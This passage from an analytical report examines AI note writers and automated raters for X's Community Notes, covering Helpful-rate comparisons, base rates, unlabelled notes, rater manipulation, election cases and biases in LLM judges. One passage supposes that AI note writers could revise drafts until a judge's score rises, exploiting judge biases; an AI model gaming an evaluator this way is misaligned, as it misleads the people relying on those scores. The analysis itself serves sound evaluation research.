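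Part of this success may come from speed. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* shows how much timing can affect comparisons between AI and human notes. In the study, an independent AI note writer published 1,614 notes on X over three months. Of these, 13.1% became Helpful, compared with 18.0% of the human notes on the same posts. But where a post had both kinds, about two-thirds of the human notes had come first, and early notes have more time to collect ratings. The median human note had 51 ratings, while the median AI note had 22. When the researchers recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes averaged slightly higher, at 0.21 against 0.18.

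When the Community Writer and another writer both proposed a note on a post, the Community Writer had the first surviving note 60% of the time. Compared only with other AI note writers, it had the first surviving note 95% of the time. This speed benefits readers, who see a correction sooner, but it also means that a higher Helpful rate doesn't prove better writing or screening.

Miller and colleagues built the system they were evaluating, and all six work on Community Notes. They acknowledge that they compared the Community Writer with all other AI note writers as one group, without allowing for differences in cost or in the feeds they used. Its lead over that group in the share of notes rated Helpful was statistically significant but not overwhelming (p = 0.037). The comparison covered notes with a verdict, notes with at least ten ratings, and notes that their writers had deleted.

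Outside counts support the volume figures. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. DiResta (2026) reports in *Briefing* that six accounts running the Community Writer, all operated by X, wrote 55% of Helpful notes in September and more than 90% of all notes by AI note writers.

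Outside evidence on quality is less favorable. Counting deleted notes, DiResta found that about 9% of the six accounts' notes became Helpful, similar to the best of the other AI note writers and lower than the rates of some of the most prolific human writers. This doesn't contradict Miller and colleagues' result, because their comparison group also included weaker programs. But it suggests that the extensive screening doesn't give the Community Writer an unusually high success rate. The screening may instead let it keep an ordinary success rate while drawing on much larger and less promising feeds.

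Miller and colleagues describe AI note writing as additional to human work. The number of notes becoming Helpful each day rose by 86% between the start of September 2025 and late September 2026, and 42% of the posts with a Helpful note in June had no human-written proposal. But if the Community Writer produced 55% of a total that had grown from 100 to 186, all other writers, including other AI note writers, produced about 84, roughly 16% fewer Helpful notes than before. Some of that decline may have happened anyway, since the share of notes rated Helpful had been falling since 2024. Some people may also have stopped writing notes on posts that already had one.

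These figures leave out collaborative notes, a pilot feature that can generate several notes for one post. They describe the system in June, and its models and cut-offs may have changed since. X still calls the interface for AI note writers a pilot in its developer documentation.

No other large platform appears to have described comparable automation. Meta's *Community Notes* page states that the community, not the company, decides what gets written and rated. YouTube and TikTok also rely on human raters.

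## What does accuracy mean when the crowd's verdict is the answer key?

Apart from a few small human audits, nearly every accuracy figure so far compares a model's answer with the note's status on X. That comparison suits a developer who wants to predict which notes X will display. But readers of these figures usually want to know whether the model can tell a sound note from an unsound one. The crowd's verdict is a rather poor proxy for that, because few notes become Helpful, most never get a verdict, and the crowd fails to approve many accurate notes.

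### When only one note in ten becomes Helpful

Suppose a model correctly classifies 85% of the notes that would become Helpful and 85% of all other notes. It receives 1,000 notes, of which 100 would become Helpful, roughly the share on X. The model approves 85 of those 100 and 135 of the other 900, so only 85 of its 220 approvals, or 39%, are right. A program that rejected all 1,000 notes would be 90% accurate, compared with the model's 85%, but would miss all 100 Helpful notes.

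The cause is the base rate, the share of all notes that truly belong to a class. If *b* is the share of notes that would become Helpful, *t* the share of those that the model approves, and *f* the share of the other notes that it approves, then

share of approvals that are right = *tb* ÷ (*tb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

The table applies this formula to the same model, with *t* at 85% and *f* at 15%, for three sets of 1,000 notes.

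| Notes that would become Helpful | Right approvals | Wrong approvals | Share of approvals that are right | Accuracy of rejecting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 680 | 30 | 96% | 20% |
| 500 | 425 | 75 | 85% | 50% |
| 100 | 85 | 135 | 39% | 90% |

Researchers have mostly tested models under the conditions in the upper rows. Wu and colleagues compared their judges on 1,000 notes, 800 of them Helpful, and Franzmeyer and colleagues used equal numbers of each class. GPT-4's precision of 75% on that balanced set means it was three times as likely to approve a Helpful note as a Not Helpful one. If only 10% of notes were Helpful and its approval rates for each class stayed the same, 25% of its approvals would be right.

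The model in the bottom row has a macro-F1 of 0.72 and the program that rejects everything has 0.47, so this metric at least ranks them correctly. But a score of 0.72 doesn't show that most of the model's approvals are wrong. For nine in ten of them to be right at this base rate, the model would have to cut its wrong approvals from 135 to about nine, or 1% of the notes that aren't good, while still approving 85 of the 100 good ones.

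The same arithmetic makes it hard to judge a filter by its output. When X's Community Writer submitted notes on posts from its largest feed, about 10% of those posts ended up with a Helpful note. A filter that is right 85% of the time would produce the same result if only 2% of the drafts were good enough, so the low rate doesn't show that the screening was weak.

### Notes without a verdict

On X, a note gets a verdict only if its raters agree. Xing et al., Franzmeyer et al., and Wu et al. all tested their models only on notes with a verdict, so their results don't show how well the models would judge the other notes. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels. A bank has the same problem if it trains a model on its past loans. It finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them, so it can't tell how well the model would judge the applicants it turned away.

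These tests leave out most notes. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, analysed the 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings that X had published by March 2025. Among notes that called a post misleading, 12.0% became Helpful, 2.8% became Not Helpful and 85.2% had no verdict.

The notes with a verdict are also the easy ones. In the *Deliberative Curation* replay of 824 Helpful and 846 Not Helpful notes, a plain majority matched the official result 99.1% of the time and differed on only about 15 notes. Even among notes with only five to 15 ratings, it matched 98.0% of the time.

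But the replay contains no notes that ended at Needs More Ratings, as most notes with one-sided support do. The note from the worked example at the start, with 90% approval and a score of 0.3, would not have been in the sample.

The majority rule would do much worse on all notes. In the proportions that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found, 1,000 notes would include 120 Helpful, 28 Not Helpful and 852 undecided. The rule would approve nearly all of the 120 and almost none of the 28. If it also approved a quarter of the undecided notes, only 36% of its approvals would match the official outcome. A quarter is a cautious guess, since 59.5% of all ratings are "helpful". A model that scores 99% on settled notes could have the same weakness, which a test on settled notes alone would not reveal.

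Researchers can't solve this just by adding the undecided notes to the test, because they then have to choose the right answer for each one. If they count every undecided note as a rejection, they penalise a model for approving a sound note that nobody rated. If they make "undecided" a third class, a model can score well by predicting which posts will attract few raters, which has little to do with the quality of a note. That class would also combine notes that few people rated with notes that raters disagreed about.

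### Good notes that the algorithm suppresses

Nobody knows how many of the notes that X never displayed were good. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong and colleagues ran a simulation in which they set each note's quality in advance, so they could count the good notes that went unpublished. In runs with only honest raters, the algorithm left just 1.3% of good notes unpublished when 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes. When the researchers copied the sparse pattern of real ratings, with 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, it left roughly 40% or more of the good notes unpublished. That share passed 80% when raters differed greatly in leniency. When the notes were highly polarised, almost 80% of those the algorithm published were unhelpful.

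Dishonest raters did more damage. If about 12% of raters voted against every note they found helpful, no good notes appeared. X's filter for unreliable raters caught most of the dishonest raters when there were few of them, but at about 12% they had shifted the notes' statuses so far that their votes no longer looked unusual. Dishonest raters who attacked only one side's notes had to make up about 20% of raters to suppress them, and the other side's notes still appeared as before. Where honest raters were polarised or rated mainly one side's notes, dishonest raters could suppress 90% of the notes they targeted with as few as 5% of raters.

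These percentages come from a simplified simulation in which each note, unlike real notes, has a single true helpfulness value. The worst results also assume saboteurs who reject every good note. The simulation shows how the algorithm can fail, but it can't measure how many real notes have failed that way.

Observations from X suggest that organised voting happens, though on a small scale. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, looked for foreign manipulation in a year of notes and found no strong evidence that any had worked. But its report, *The trust-consensus paradox* (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025), describes an influencer with more than 100,000 followers who claimed that Hurricane Milton was manufactured, then asked followers to vote against the note on the post. Unhelpful ratings surged within an hour, and the note disappeared. A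 small group can have a large influence even without such an appeal, because some contributors rate far more notes than most do. The average contributor had rated 117.5 notes, while the median contributor had rated only 29. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026) links the most active contributors to the stability of notes.

Suppression also distorts the scores of good models. If the crowd approved 60 of 100 sound notes, the rate in the milder simulations, a model that approved all 100 and nothing else would be scored as wrong on 40 of them. A model that matched the crowd's verdicts perfectly would get a perfect score while blocking the same 40 sound notes.

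### Elections and other divisive subjects

The bridging algorithm should have the most trouble where people are most divided, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tested this. They estimated X users' political positions from which members of parliament the users followed, then compared those positions with the viewpoint factors the algorithm infers from ratings. In all 13 countries they studied, the viewpoint factor closely followed the main political divide, so the algorithm was working as X designed it. They then compared notes about four elections with all notes from the same weeks.

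| Election | Election notes that became Helpful | All notes that became Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

Of the notes about scams, fraud and impersonation, 39% were rated Helpful, more than five times the share for notes on the American election. Any dataset built from Helpful notes therefore overrepresents scams and underrepresents elections, unless its builders correct for this.

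A low success rate doesn't prove that accurate notes failed, since election notes may be worse than others. De la Fuente and colleagues reviewed the 25 proposed notes with the most votes around the 2024 American election and judged only 11 to be accurate, necessary and in line with X's standards. But X had published only two of the 25, so the crowd had also passed over at least nine of the 11 good notes.

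The clearest case is a rumour about Spencer Pratt, the conservative challenger in the Los Angeles mayoral election of June 2026. On the night of June 3, the Associated Press's automated feed added about 24,000 votes to the totals of one group of candidates. Sixty seconds later it added the votes for another group, which included Pratt. The rumour began with a screenshot from the minute between the updates, and posts claimed that he had received none of 24,000 votes. He had received 21,870 across the two updates, more than either of his main rivals. The county's published results disproved the claim, and a federal prosecutor appointed under Donald Trump reviewed the records and called it false.

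DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, found 60 notes on 29 posts that made the claim and had about 25 million views between them. Fifty-one of the notes corrected the claim and eight defended it. By June 10, none had reached Helpful status. The accurate notes had plenty of ratings, and a public tool that separates neglected notes from deadlocked ones classified nearly all of them as deadlocked.

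Suppose researchers tested an automated rater on those 60 notes and counted every note not marked Helpful as a rejection. A model that rejected all 60 would score 100%, while a model that approved exactly the 51 accurate notes and rejected the other nine would score 15%. If the researchers dropped the undecided notes instead, they would remove almost all of the 60 from the test.

X could reply that the algorithm worked as intended, and that a note one side rejects may not persuade that side anyway. De la Fuente and colleagues suggest that confidence in the programme could fall if X applied notes to contested posts more often. This is a serious argument for leaving such notes undecided. But on this view, a note's status depends on the raters' politics as well as on the note itself, so the status still doesn't measure accuracy, and a model that predicts it well has partly learned which true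 statements divide people.

### Counting the posts without a note

Several organisations have counted false posts that carried no note, and newspapers often report these counts as failures of the crowd. NewsGuard, an American company that rates the credibility of news sites, examined posts on X that spread false claims about the November 2026 midterm elections. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that only 13 of the posts carried a note and that 93.1% of "false claims" went unflagged. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) shows that this percentage is a share of posts, which, with 13 noted, implies a sample of about 188. Counted by claim, the figure is 85%, because posts spreading 23 of the 27 falsehoods had no note.

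The count measures how much falsehood reached readers without a correction. It is weaker evidence about raters, since a post can lack a note simply because nobody wrote one. In a sample of 50 popular false posts about Hurricanes Helene and Milton, de la Fuente and colleagues found a visible note on 10%, and half of the others had at least one proposed note. After the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Trump, just over 20% of 50 posts about the gunman's identity had a visible note, and only about 15% of the rest had a proposed one, so a better automated rater could not have helped with most of those posts.

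An earlier count comes closer to isolating the raters' role. Fortune (2024) reported that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined 283 misleading posts about the 2024 American election and found that 209 of them (74%) did not display accurate notes. According to Truong and colleagues, volunteers had written an accurate note for each post in the sample. The group chose the posts and judged the notes itself, so the exact percentage deserves some caution, but the result agrees with the Los Angeles case.

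### Notes that readers do see

The crowd's approvals are much more reliable. A 2024 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, also cited by de la Fuente and colleagues, found that 97% of sampled notes on posts about Covid vaccines were accurate. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report that American notes citing professional fact-checkers became Helpful 21.3% of the time, well above the average, which suggests that raters reward good evidence even if they don't always agree on it.

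This is compatible with the failures in Los Angeles, because the vaccine study estimated what share of the displayed notes were accurate, while the Los Angeles count shows what share of the accurate notes X displayed. Suppose volunteers write 500 accurate notes, along with some inaccurate ones, and X displays 100 notes, of which 97 are accurate. Then 97% of the displayed notes are accurate, but 403 of the 500 accurate notes remain hidden.

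A Helpful status is fairly good evidence that a note is accurate, at least on a subject like vaccines, but the lack of that status is very weak evidence that a note is inaccurate. A model is therefore probably right when it approves a note that the crowd also approved, but if it approves a note that the crowd left undecided, it is marked wrong even though it may be right.

Even the 97% depends on what "accurate" means, since only about three-quarters of the crowd-approved health notes passed Wu and colleagues' stricter checks against their sources.

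### What a better test would need

To find out whether a model recognises accurate notes, researchers need labels that don't come from the crowd. Specialists could check each note against primary records, such as Los Angeles County's results, without seeing the note's status or the model's answer. Using their labels in a test wouldn't give them control over what anyone sees on X, which turned to volunteers partly because many users distrust professional fact-checkers. To address that distrust, researchers can publish the record behind each label and report separately on notes on which the specialists disagreed.

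Some notes will have no factual label. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, makes this point about notes on Meta's platforms during the midterms. A note that adds background to a politician's boast may be useful without showing that any part of the boast is false, so a test would have to grade usefulness separately from accuracy.

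The sample also has to include undecided notes. A random draw of 1,000 notes would contain about 850 undecided notes and fewer than 30 rated Not Helpful, so researchers would have to draw extra Not Helpful notes and then weight the results to match the real proportions. For undecided notes with few ratings, they could recruit more raters who usually disagree with each other. That would show which notes had simply received too few ratings and which would have stayed undecided however many people rated them.

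A single average can hide large differences between topics and over time. The model in the worked example is right 85% of the time on every kind of note, but 78% of its approvals of scam notes would be right, compared with only 30% of its approvals of notes on the American election. The only reason for the gap is that a larger share of scam notes become Helpful. The share of notes that became Helpful also fell from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025, according to *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*. That drop alone would have lowered the share of the model's approvals that were right from 46% to 34%. Researchers should therefore report results by topic and by month. They should also use notes written after the model's training data end.

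Wrong approvals and wrong rejections do different kinds of harm, but accuracy weights them equally. Of the original 1,000 notes, the model wrongly approves 135 and wrongly rejects 15, while the program that rejects everything wrongly rejects 100. The model is the better choice only if a wrong rejection does at least 1.6 times as much harm as a wrong approval.

How much harm a wrong rating does depends on the model's job. If a model only decides which drafts volunteers see, a wrong approval mostly wastes their time, whereas a wrong rejection can leave a false post uncorrected. If the model decided which notes appear in public, each wrong approval would show every reader of the post a false or misleading correction. Screening carries some of that risk too. Columbia Journalism Review describes a mistaken note about footage of a "No Kings" protest, which set off accusations of manipulation against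 the broadcaster MSNBC after a screenshot of the proposed note spread before raters had finished judging it.

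## Does an automated rating favour some views, languages or kinds of note?

An accuracy figure doesn't show which notes a model gets wrong. Suppose 50 sound notes correct left-wing posts, another 50 correct right-wing posts, and a model wrongly rejects 15 of the 100. Its accuracy is 85% whether it rejects 7 notes on one side's posts and 8 on the other's, or 1 and 14. But in the second case, it rejects 2% of the sound notes on one side's posts and 28% of those on the other's.

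Bias in an automated rating can come from the model's training text or from the developer's later adjustments. It can also come from the raters whose votes the model learned to predict, or from a note's form, if the model rates long, fluent or familiar-sounding text higher.

### Underrated notes on Weibo

Users of the Chinese platform Weibo submit notes through Weibo Annotations, and since May 2025 the company has paid 5 to 50 yuan for eligible approved notes. The company decides which notes appear, so approval reflects its judgement rather than a crowd's. Fan and colleagues collected separate human ratings for NoteHabitat, a benchmark from November 2026.

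In the quality task, a model scores each note from 1 to 5 on relevance, evidence, objectivity, helpfulness and fluency. For evidence, the scale runs from 1 for a bare assertion to 5 for specific, traceable support for the conclusion. Six experienced users of Weibo Annotations independently rated the 2,000 test notes, and Fan and colleagues averaged their scores. The table gives the average size of the models' errors in points on three of the five dimensions, and the correlation between the models' scores and the human scores across all five.

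| Model | Relevance | Evidence | Objectivity | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, prompted | 0.53 | 1.72 | 1.69 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted | 0.39 | 1.34 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, prompted | 1.03 | 1.24 | 1.37 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3.6, prompted | 0.75 | 1.54 | 1.45 | 0.21 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.56 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.25 |

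All four prompted models underrated the notes. GPT-6 Astra's scores were on average 1.70 points too low for evidence and 1.64 too low for objectivity. Its average error on evidence was barely larger than this shortfall, so it must have scored nearly every note too low. A platform that used GPT-6 Astra's scores and required a 3 for evidence would typically reject a note that people had given a 4.

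Adding 1.7 points to every score would remove the shortfall but wouldn't change the correlation. A correlation of 0.25 means a model's scores account for only about 6% of the variation in the human ones. The fine-tuned encoders' scores correlate no better with the human ones, so their smaller errors probably come mostly from matching the general level of the human scores.

Noisy human scores could explain some of this, and Fan and colleagues don't report how well the six raters agreed. Noise lowers a correlation according to

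observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

where reliability is the share of the variation in the human averages that isn't noise. If a model's true correlation with quality were 0.8, reliability would have to be about 0.1 to bring it down to 0.25. Any two of the six raters would then agree hardly better than chance. That is less far-fetched than it sounds, because the test favoured notes that Weibo had displayed. If most of those were about equally good, the raters' small disagreements could make up much of the variation.

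The prompts were also simple and fixed, with no worked examples. In earlier research on Weibo, a small model, Qwen3-4B, rated quality using a prompt refined on 1,350 posts. Its ratings agreed with people's at a weighted kappa of 0.66 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). With NoteHabitat's plain prompt, the same model's ratings had a correlation of only 0.03 with people's. The two tests used different notes and measures, but a gap this large suggests that better instructions would have helped.

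Prompts can raise or lower a judge's scores overall. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), a judge given mostly accepted answers as examples accepted answers at a rate 20 to 30 percentage points higher than people did. An equally strong skew towards rejected examples had no such effect. X's Recent Context Rejector should avoid this problem because it receives equal numbers of successes and failures.

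Training data may explain the weak results of the fine-tuned encoders, though simple prompts can't. The refined version of Qwen3-4B labelled the training notes, so the encoders learned to imitate another model's judgements rather than people's. NoteHabitat is good evidence that a fixed cut-off on an untested model's scores would block well-supported notes, but weaker evidence that models can't recognise a good note.

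NoteHabitat also tested whether models apply a rule equally to comments for and against a note. Six language models were asked to find abusive comments under notes. They found 65.5% of the abusive comments that opposed a note, but only 42.9% of those that supported one. The test set had just 67 abusive supporting comments, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

### Political leanings

No study appears to have measured a model's political lean when it rates community notes. In the closest research, models judge news sites, posts and policy proposals.

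How a model rates news outlets matters because most notes depend on links. *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) compared six models' classifications of 2,286 news sites as reliable or unreliable with NewsGuard's ratings. The models identified 85 to 97% of the unreliable sites but did worse on the reliable ones, of which Llama 4 Maverick got 35% wrong. They misclassified reliable right-leaning outlets more often than reliable outlets in the centre or on the left. The models relied partly on reputation. Gemini 1.5 Flash had an F1 of 0.86 when given a site's homepage and still had 0.78 when given only the web address. A model like this might mark down a note for linking to a conservative newspaper even if the article was correct.

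*News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans* (Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt, 2026) compared three open models' ratings of 47 American and German news outlets with experts' ratings and the public's perceptions. The models' ratings closely matched the experts'. For American outlets, the models' ratings were closer to the perceptions of the centre-left than to those of other political camps, while the German results were more mixed.

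Automated raters that search the web also choose the evidence they check a note against. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) found that, by default, the sources that six models cited leaned left. When a model had stored information that the user was a Republican, the first three sources moved to the right, by the equivalent of swapping one left-leaning source for a right-leaning one in about one in five answers. The change was statistically significant only for GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

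*@Grok Is This True?* covers 1.67 million fact-check requests that X users sent to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. Both models rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often than other posts. Professional fact-checkers and crowds do the same, so the difference may come from the posts rather than from bias in the models. Verdict counts alone can't show whether the models are biased, because the two parties' supporters post different claims.

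A better test keeps the claim the same and changes only the description of who posted it. AlDahoul and Zaki (2026), in *From Leniency to Suspicion*, did this with 552 politically neutral claims that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated. They described the poster as a proud Democrat, a proud Republican or neither, and compared open models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Post-training made Llama 3.1 70B and Tülu 3 70B more inclined to judge a claim false when the poster was a Republican rather than a Democrat, and moved OLMo 2 32B in the opposite direction. The largest change, in Tülu 3, was roughly 2.6 percentage points for a claim the model was unsure about, and the other two were a point or less. AlDahoul and Zaki didn't test party labels on commercial models.

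X builds its rejectors from Grok, which is marketed as an alternative to left-leaning models. PsyPost's *Grok's views mirror other top AI models despite anti-woke branding* reports that Grok's verdicts on disputed claims about climate change, creationism and Donald Trump's honesty nevertheless resembled those of other leading models.

*PoliticsBench* (2026) used three judges to score the political slant of texts. Grok 4.1 was the furthest right and GPT-4.1 mini the furthest left, but their scores agreed closely (kappa of 0.84 to 0.91). A clearly left-wing answer scored 50, a clearly right-wing one −62, and one meant to be balanced 15.5. Either the judges share an off-centre midpoint or the answer wasn't quite balanced, and we can't tell which from the judges' agreement. X has trained its own versions of Grok further on notes, which may have changed their leanings.

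Many reports of left-leaning models rely on political questionnaires, which may not predict how a model decides concrete cases. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave models questions from Smartvote, a Swiss voting guide, and then real Swiss referendums. The models agreed most with the left and least with the right on Smartvote, but most with centre parties on the referendums. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) also used real votes, but found left-leaning or centrist tendencies along with a clear bias against right-wing conservative parties. A model's lean on a questionnaire therefore doesn't establish how it would rate notes, nor does the lack of a lean on one set of votes.

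A model's leanings may also matter more when the evidence is poor. *Polistemics* (Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues, 2026) tested how three models explained parties' positions in the 2025 German and Dutch elections. In the German test, the models' answers scored 97% for faithfulness, impartiality and suitable caution when the evidence was clear, 85% when it was vague and 80% when it was contradictory. The failures varied with the party's name and the language of the answer, which suggests that the models were filling gaps with prior assumptions about each party. Notes that divide raters often concern disputes with conflicting sources, so a model could look neutral on most notes and still favour one side on these.

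Researchers could use X's public data to test a model for viewpoint bias directly. They could take notes with similar helpfulness scores and check whether the model's ratings rise or fall with the notes' viewpoint factors. If the ratings were lower for notes further to one side, the model would have a lean that isn't in the crowd's bridging score.

### What a model learns from the votes

Fine-tuned raters also learn from what X's contributors write and approve. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) found that contributors tend to write notes that appeal to their own side. The correlation between a writer's position and that of their notes was 0.54 on the main political divide and 0.36 on a second divide over trust in institutions. If one side writes more notes, more of the training examples will reflect its concerns and way of arguing.

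The bridging algorithm keeps most one-sided notes from becoming Helpful, although biased raters can distort its results. A model trained on those results is therefore unlikely to simply favour the views of the larger group of raters. It is more likely to give lower scores to notes on certain subjects. Few election notes become Helpful but many scam notes do, so a model can improve its accuracy by giving a lower score to any note that mentions a candidate.

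X's code excludes notes that say a post is accurate, so they are never displayed. *Fact-check?* examined posts that users had asked Grok to verify and found 2,981 such notes, 27.3% of all the notes on these posts. X had displayed none of them. A model trained to predict which notes X displays would learn that these notes never appear, however useful they are to readers.

A model can also pick up raters' preferences for certain kinds of rhetoric. In *Truth with a Twist*, Razuvayevskaya and Bontcheva (2026) used a program to detect persuasion techniques in two million notes in 72 languages. The number of techniques in a note had almost no relationship with its ratings (a correlation of 0.04), but some individual techniques did. When a note that oversimplified the consequences of something was compared with one that didn't, the oversimplified note had the better average rating about 63% of the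 time, ignoring ties. Notes with patriotic appeals had the better rating in only 43% of such comparisons, so raters penalised some kinds of rhetoric.

Raters may have favoured these notes for their subject rather than the technique. The crowd rates scam warnings highly, and a warning that anyone who clicks will lose their savings could count as an oversimplified consequence. Either way, a model trained on the votes would learn to reward the wording, even in notes unrelated to scams.

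### Languages

Researchers have tested automated raters mainly in English. Of the eight note datasets that Fan and colleagues compare, four are only in English, three cover several languages, and one, NoteHabitat, is in Chinese.

In the one comparison available, Xing and colleagues' best verdict scores were about the same for English notes as for notes in all other languages combined. But Japanese and Spanish make up nearly half of the non-English notes, so good results in those two languages could hide poor results in others, such as Greek or Polish.

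X's classifiers could be less accurate in some languages without anyone outside the company knowing, since Miller and colleagues gave no accuracy figures for ClaimOpinion in any language. ClaimOpinion is built on DistilRoBERTa, which was trained on English text. Unless X translates notes first, its performance on a Greek note depends on how much Greek was in the fine-tuning data.

Large language models can process many languages, but they don't always give the same answer in each. Barmettler put the same political questions to models in different languages. GPT-5.4's answers were consistent across languages 98% of the time, and a Mistral model's only 50%. Translating a note could therefore change its score, even if its facts and sources stay the same.

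Small languages also have too few human raters. According to *Two Fault Lines*, many notes in these languages never get enough ratings for a verdict, but those that do become Helpful at least as often as notes worldwide. The shortage of raters should do little harm to a model trained only on notes with a verdict. But a model trained to predict which posts will end up with a Helpful note can learn that Greek posts rarely do, and pass over them. X's Notable Post Model is trained to make this prediction, and the post's language is one of its inputs. If it learned this pattern, the Community Writer would draft fewer notes in the languages that already have the fewest.

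Automated raters could still do the most good in these languages, because sound notes in them take the longest to get votes. But automated raters also have the fewest past votes to learn from in these languages. *Two Fault Lines* suggests recruiting raters in specific languages and using machine translation so more people can rate each note, which would produce real ratings instead of predicted ones.

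### Length, order and self-preference

Studies from 2023 found that LLM judges strongly preferred longer answers. That preference has largely disappeared, at least in ordinary comparisons. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 models. For every model, the correlation between the difference in length of two answers and the judge's choice was below 0.011, so length accounted for about 0.01% of the variation in verdicts. The answers were replies to general questions, not notes, but X limits notes to 280 characters, which leaves even less room for length to matter.

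The order of the answers affected some models more than others. Qwen 3 8B chose the answer in its favoured position about 69% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash about 63%, compared with 50.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash also gave almost the same verdicts when Norman and colleagues repeated the questions, so a judge can be consistent and still biased. Position bias is a risk for any check that compares two notes, as X's Revision Rejector does. Asking the Helpfulness Rejector five times about each draft reduces random variation but not a consistent bias.

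*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) reports less reassuring results. Its benchmark alters texts to trigger 12 kinds of bias, including biases towards length, authority and an assertive tone. Most judges showed severe bias of several kinds, and even Claude 3.7 Sonnet was highly susceptible to some. Norman and colleagues' finding on length could still hold, because a judge may ignore length in ordinary answers but respond to text designed to exploit it. AI note writers could end up producing such text, because they can revise a draft until its score improves.

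There is less evidence on whether judges favour notes by their own model family, known as self-preference. This is a concern on X, where versions of Grok both write and screen notes. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) used four judges to look for political bias in Wikipedia and in Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that Grok writes. All four, including Grok, found more in Grokipedia. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4.1 passed o3's notes slightly more often than its own, though OpenAI made both models. Neither study suggests a large self-preference, but neither tested Grok on notes. A simple precaution is to use judges from other model families, as Peters and colleagues did.

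A model trained on human ratings may also learn to prefer machine-written text. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* found that raters on the left, centre and right all rated AI notes more favourably than human-written ones.

### Can developers measure and correct the bias?

Human raters are biased too, so a model's bias is best compared with that of the raters it would replace or screen notes for. Supporters of automated rating can also argue that a model's bias is easier to measure and correct than people's.

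Bias is generally easier to measure in a language model than in a human rater. For their main experiment, AlDahoul and Zaki showed models the same post from the same account and changed only the poster's job, for example from line cook to accountant. They sent 36,000 requests to each of seven commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, and none judged claims false more often when the poster had a lower-status job. Nobody could run this test on a human rater, who would remember the post from the first version.

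Such audits are also easy to get wrong. In one model, post-training changed the effect of a favourite-colour emoji in the poster's profile as much as it changed the effect of the poster's job, so an audit needs meaningless details as a baseline. Five of the 11 open models that AlDahoul and Zaki tried failed basic checks, such as telling true claims from false ones. Results don't carry over between models either, so a platform would have to repeat the audit every time it changed its model. Tülu 3 and Meta's version of Llama 3.1 start from the same base model, but only Tülu 3 became more likely to judge claims false when the poster had a lower-status job.

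Some biases are simple to correct. A developer can ask for each comparison twice, reversing the order the second time. In earlier research that Norman and colleagues cite, this raised judges' consistency from about 60% to 85%. Removing the account's name and party from the input keeps those labels from affecting the score, although the post's wording may still reveal its author's politics.

Political lean is much harder to correct, because nobody knows what the unbiased result would be. When only the party label on a neutral claim changes, the correct difference is zero, but real notes have no such standard. Suppose 60 of 100 notes correcting the council's opponents over gas stoves are sound, but only 40 of 100 notes correcting its supporters are. A model that judged every note correctly would approve 60 of the first group and 40 of the second, and might look biased. If the developer forced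 it to approve 50 on each side, it would have to reject at least ten sound notes and approve at least ten unsound ones. Calibrating the model to the crowd's ratings would save the developer from choosing a target for each side, but would copy the crowd's bias.

A small bias matters more in a model than in one human rater. A model's bias pushes every decision in the same direction, whereas human raters have different biases and the bridging algorithm requires some agreement between them. A bias that changed 2% of the Community Writer's screening decisions in June 2026 would have affected about 1,500 posts in its largest feed, which is more posts than ended up with a Helpful note.

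## Who controls an automated rater, and can its decisions be checked?

Anyone can check how X counted the volunteers' ratings, because X publishes the notes, the ratings and the code that turns ratings into statuses. According to X's *Open-source code description*, running one program on the downloaded data produces scores and statuses that match those on the live platform when X released the data. If X hid the accurate gas-stove note, the note's writer could rerun the calculation and see the ratings that kept it hidden. Xing and colleagues reran the published algorithm to label their dataset.

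The check comes late because X releases status data after a 48-hour delay, when a typical post has already collected most of its reposts. A rerun can show whether X followed its own rule, but not whether the raters were honest or whether a different rule would have been better.

X's screening models make their decisions before this public record begins. If the Community Writer drafts the accurate gas-stove note and the Helpfulness Rejector blocks it, the public data will contain no note from the Community Writer on that post. The data would look the same if the Notable Post Model had dropped the post, the language models had declined to write, or ClaimOpinion had scored the draft too low.

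### What outsiders can see of each model

X has released the Community Writer's code under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and change it. The table lists what Miller and colleagues describe as public and what they don't mention releasing.

| Part of the system | Public | No release mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Bridging algorithm | Code, notes, ratings and statuses | – |
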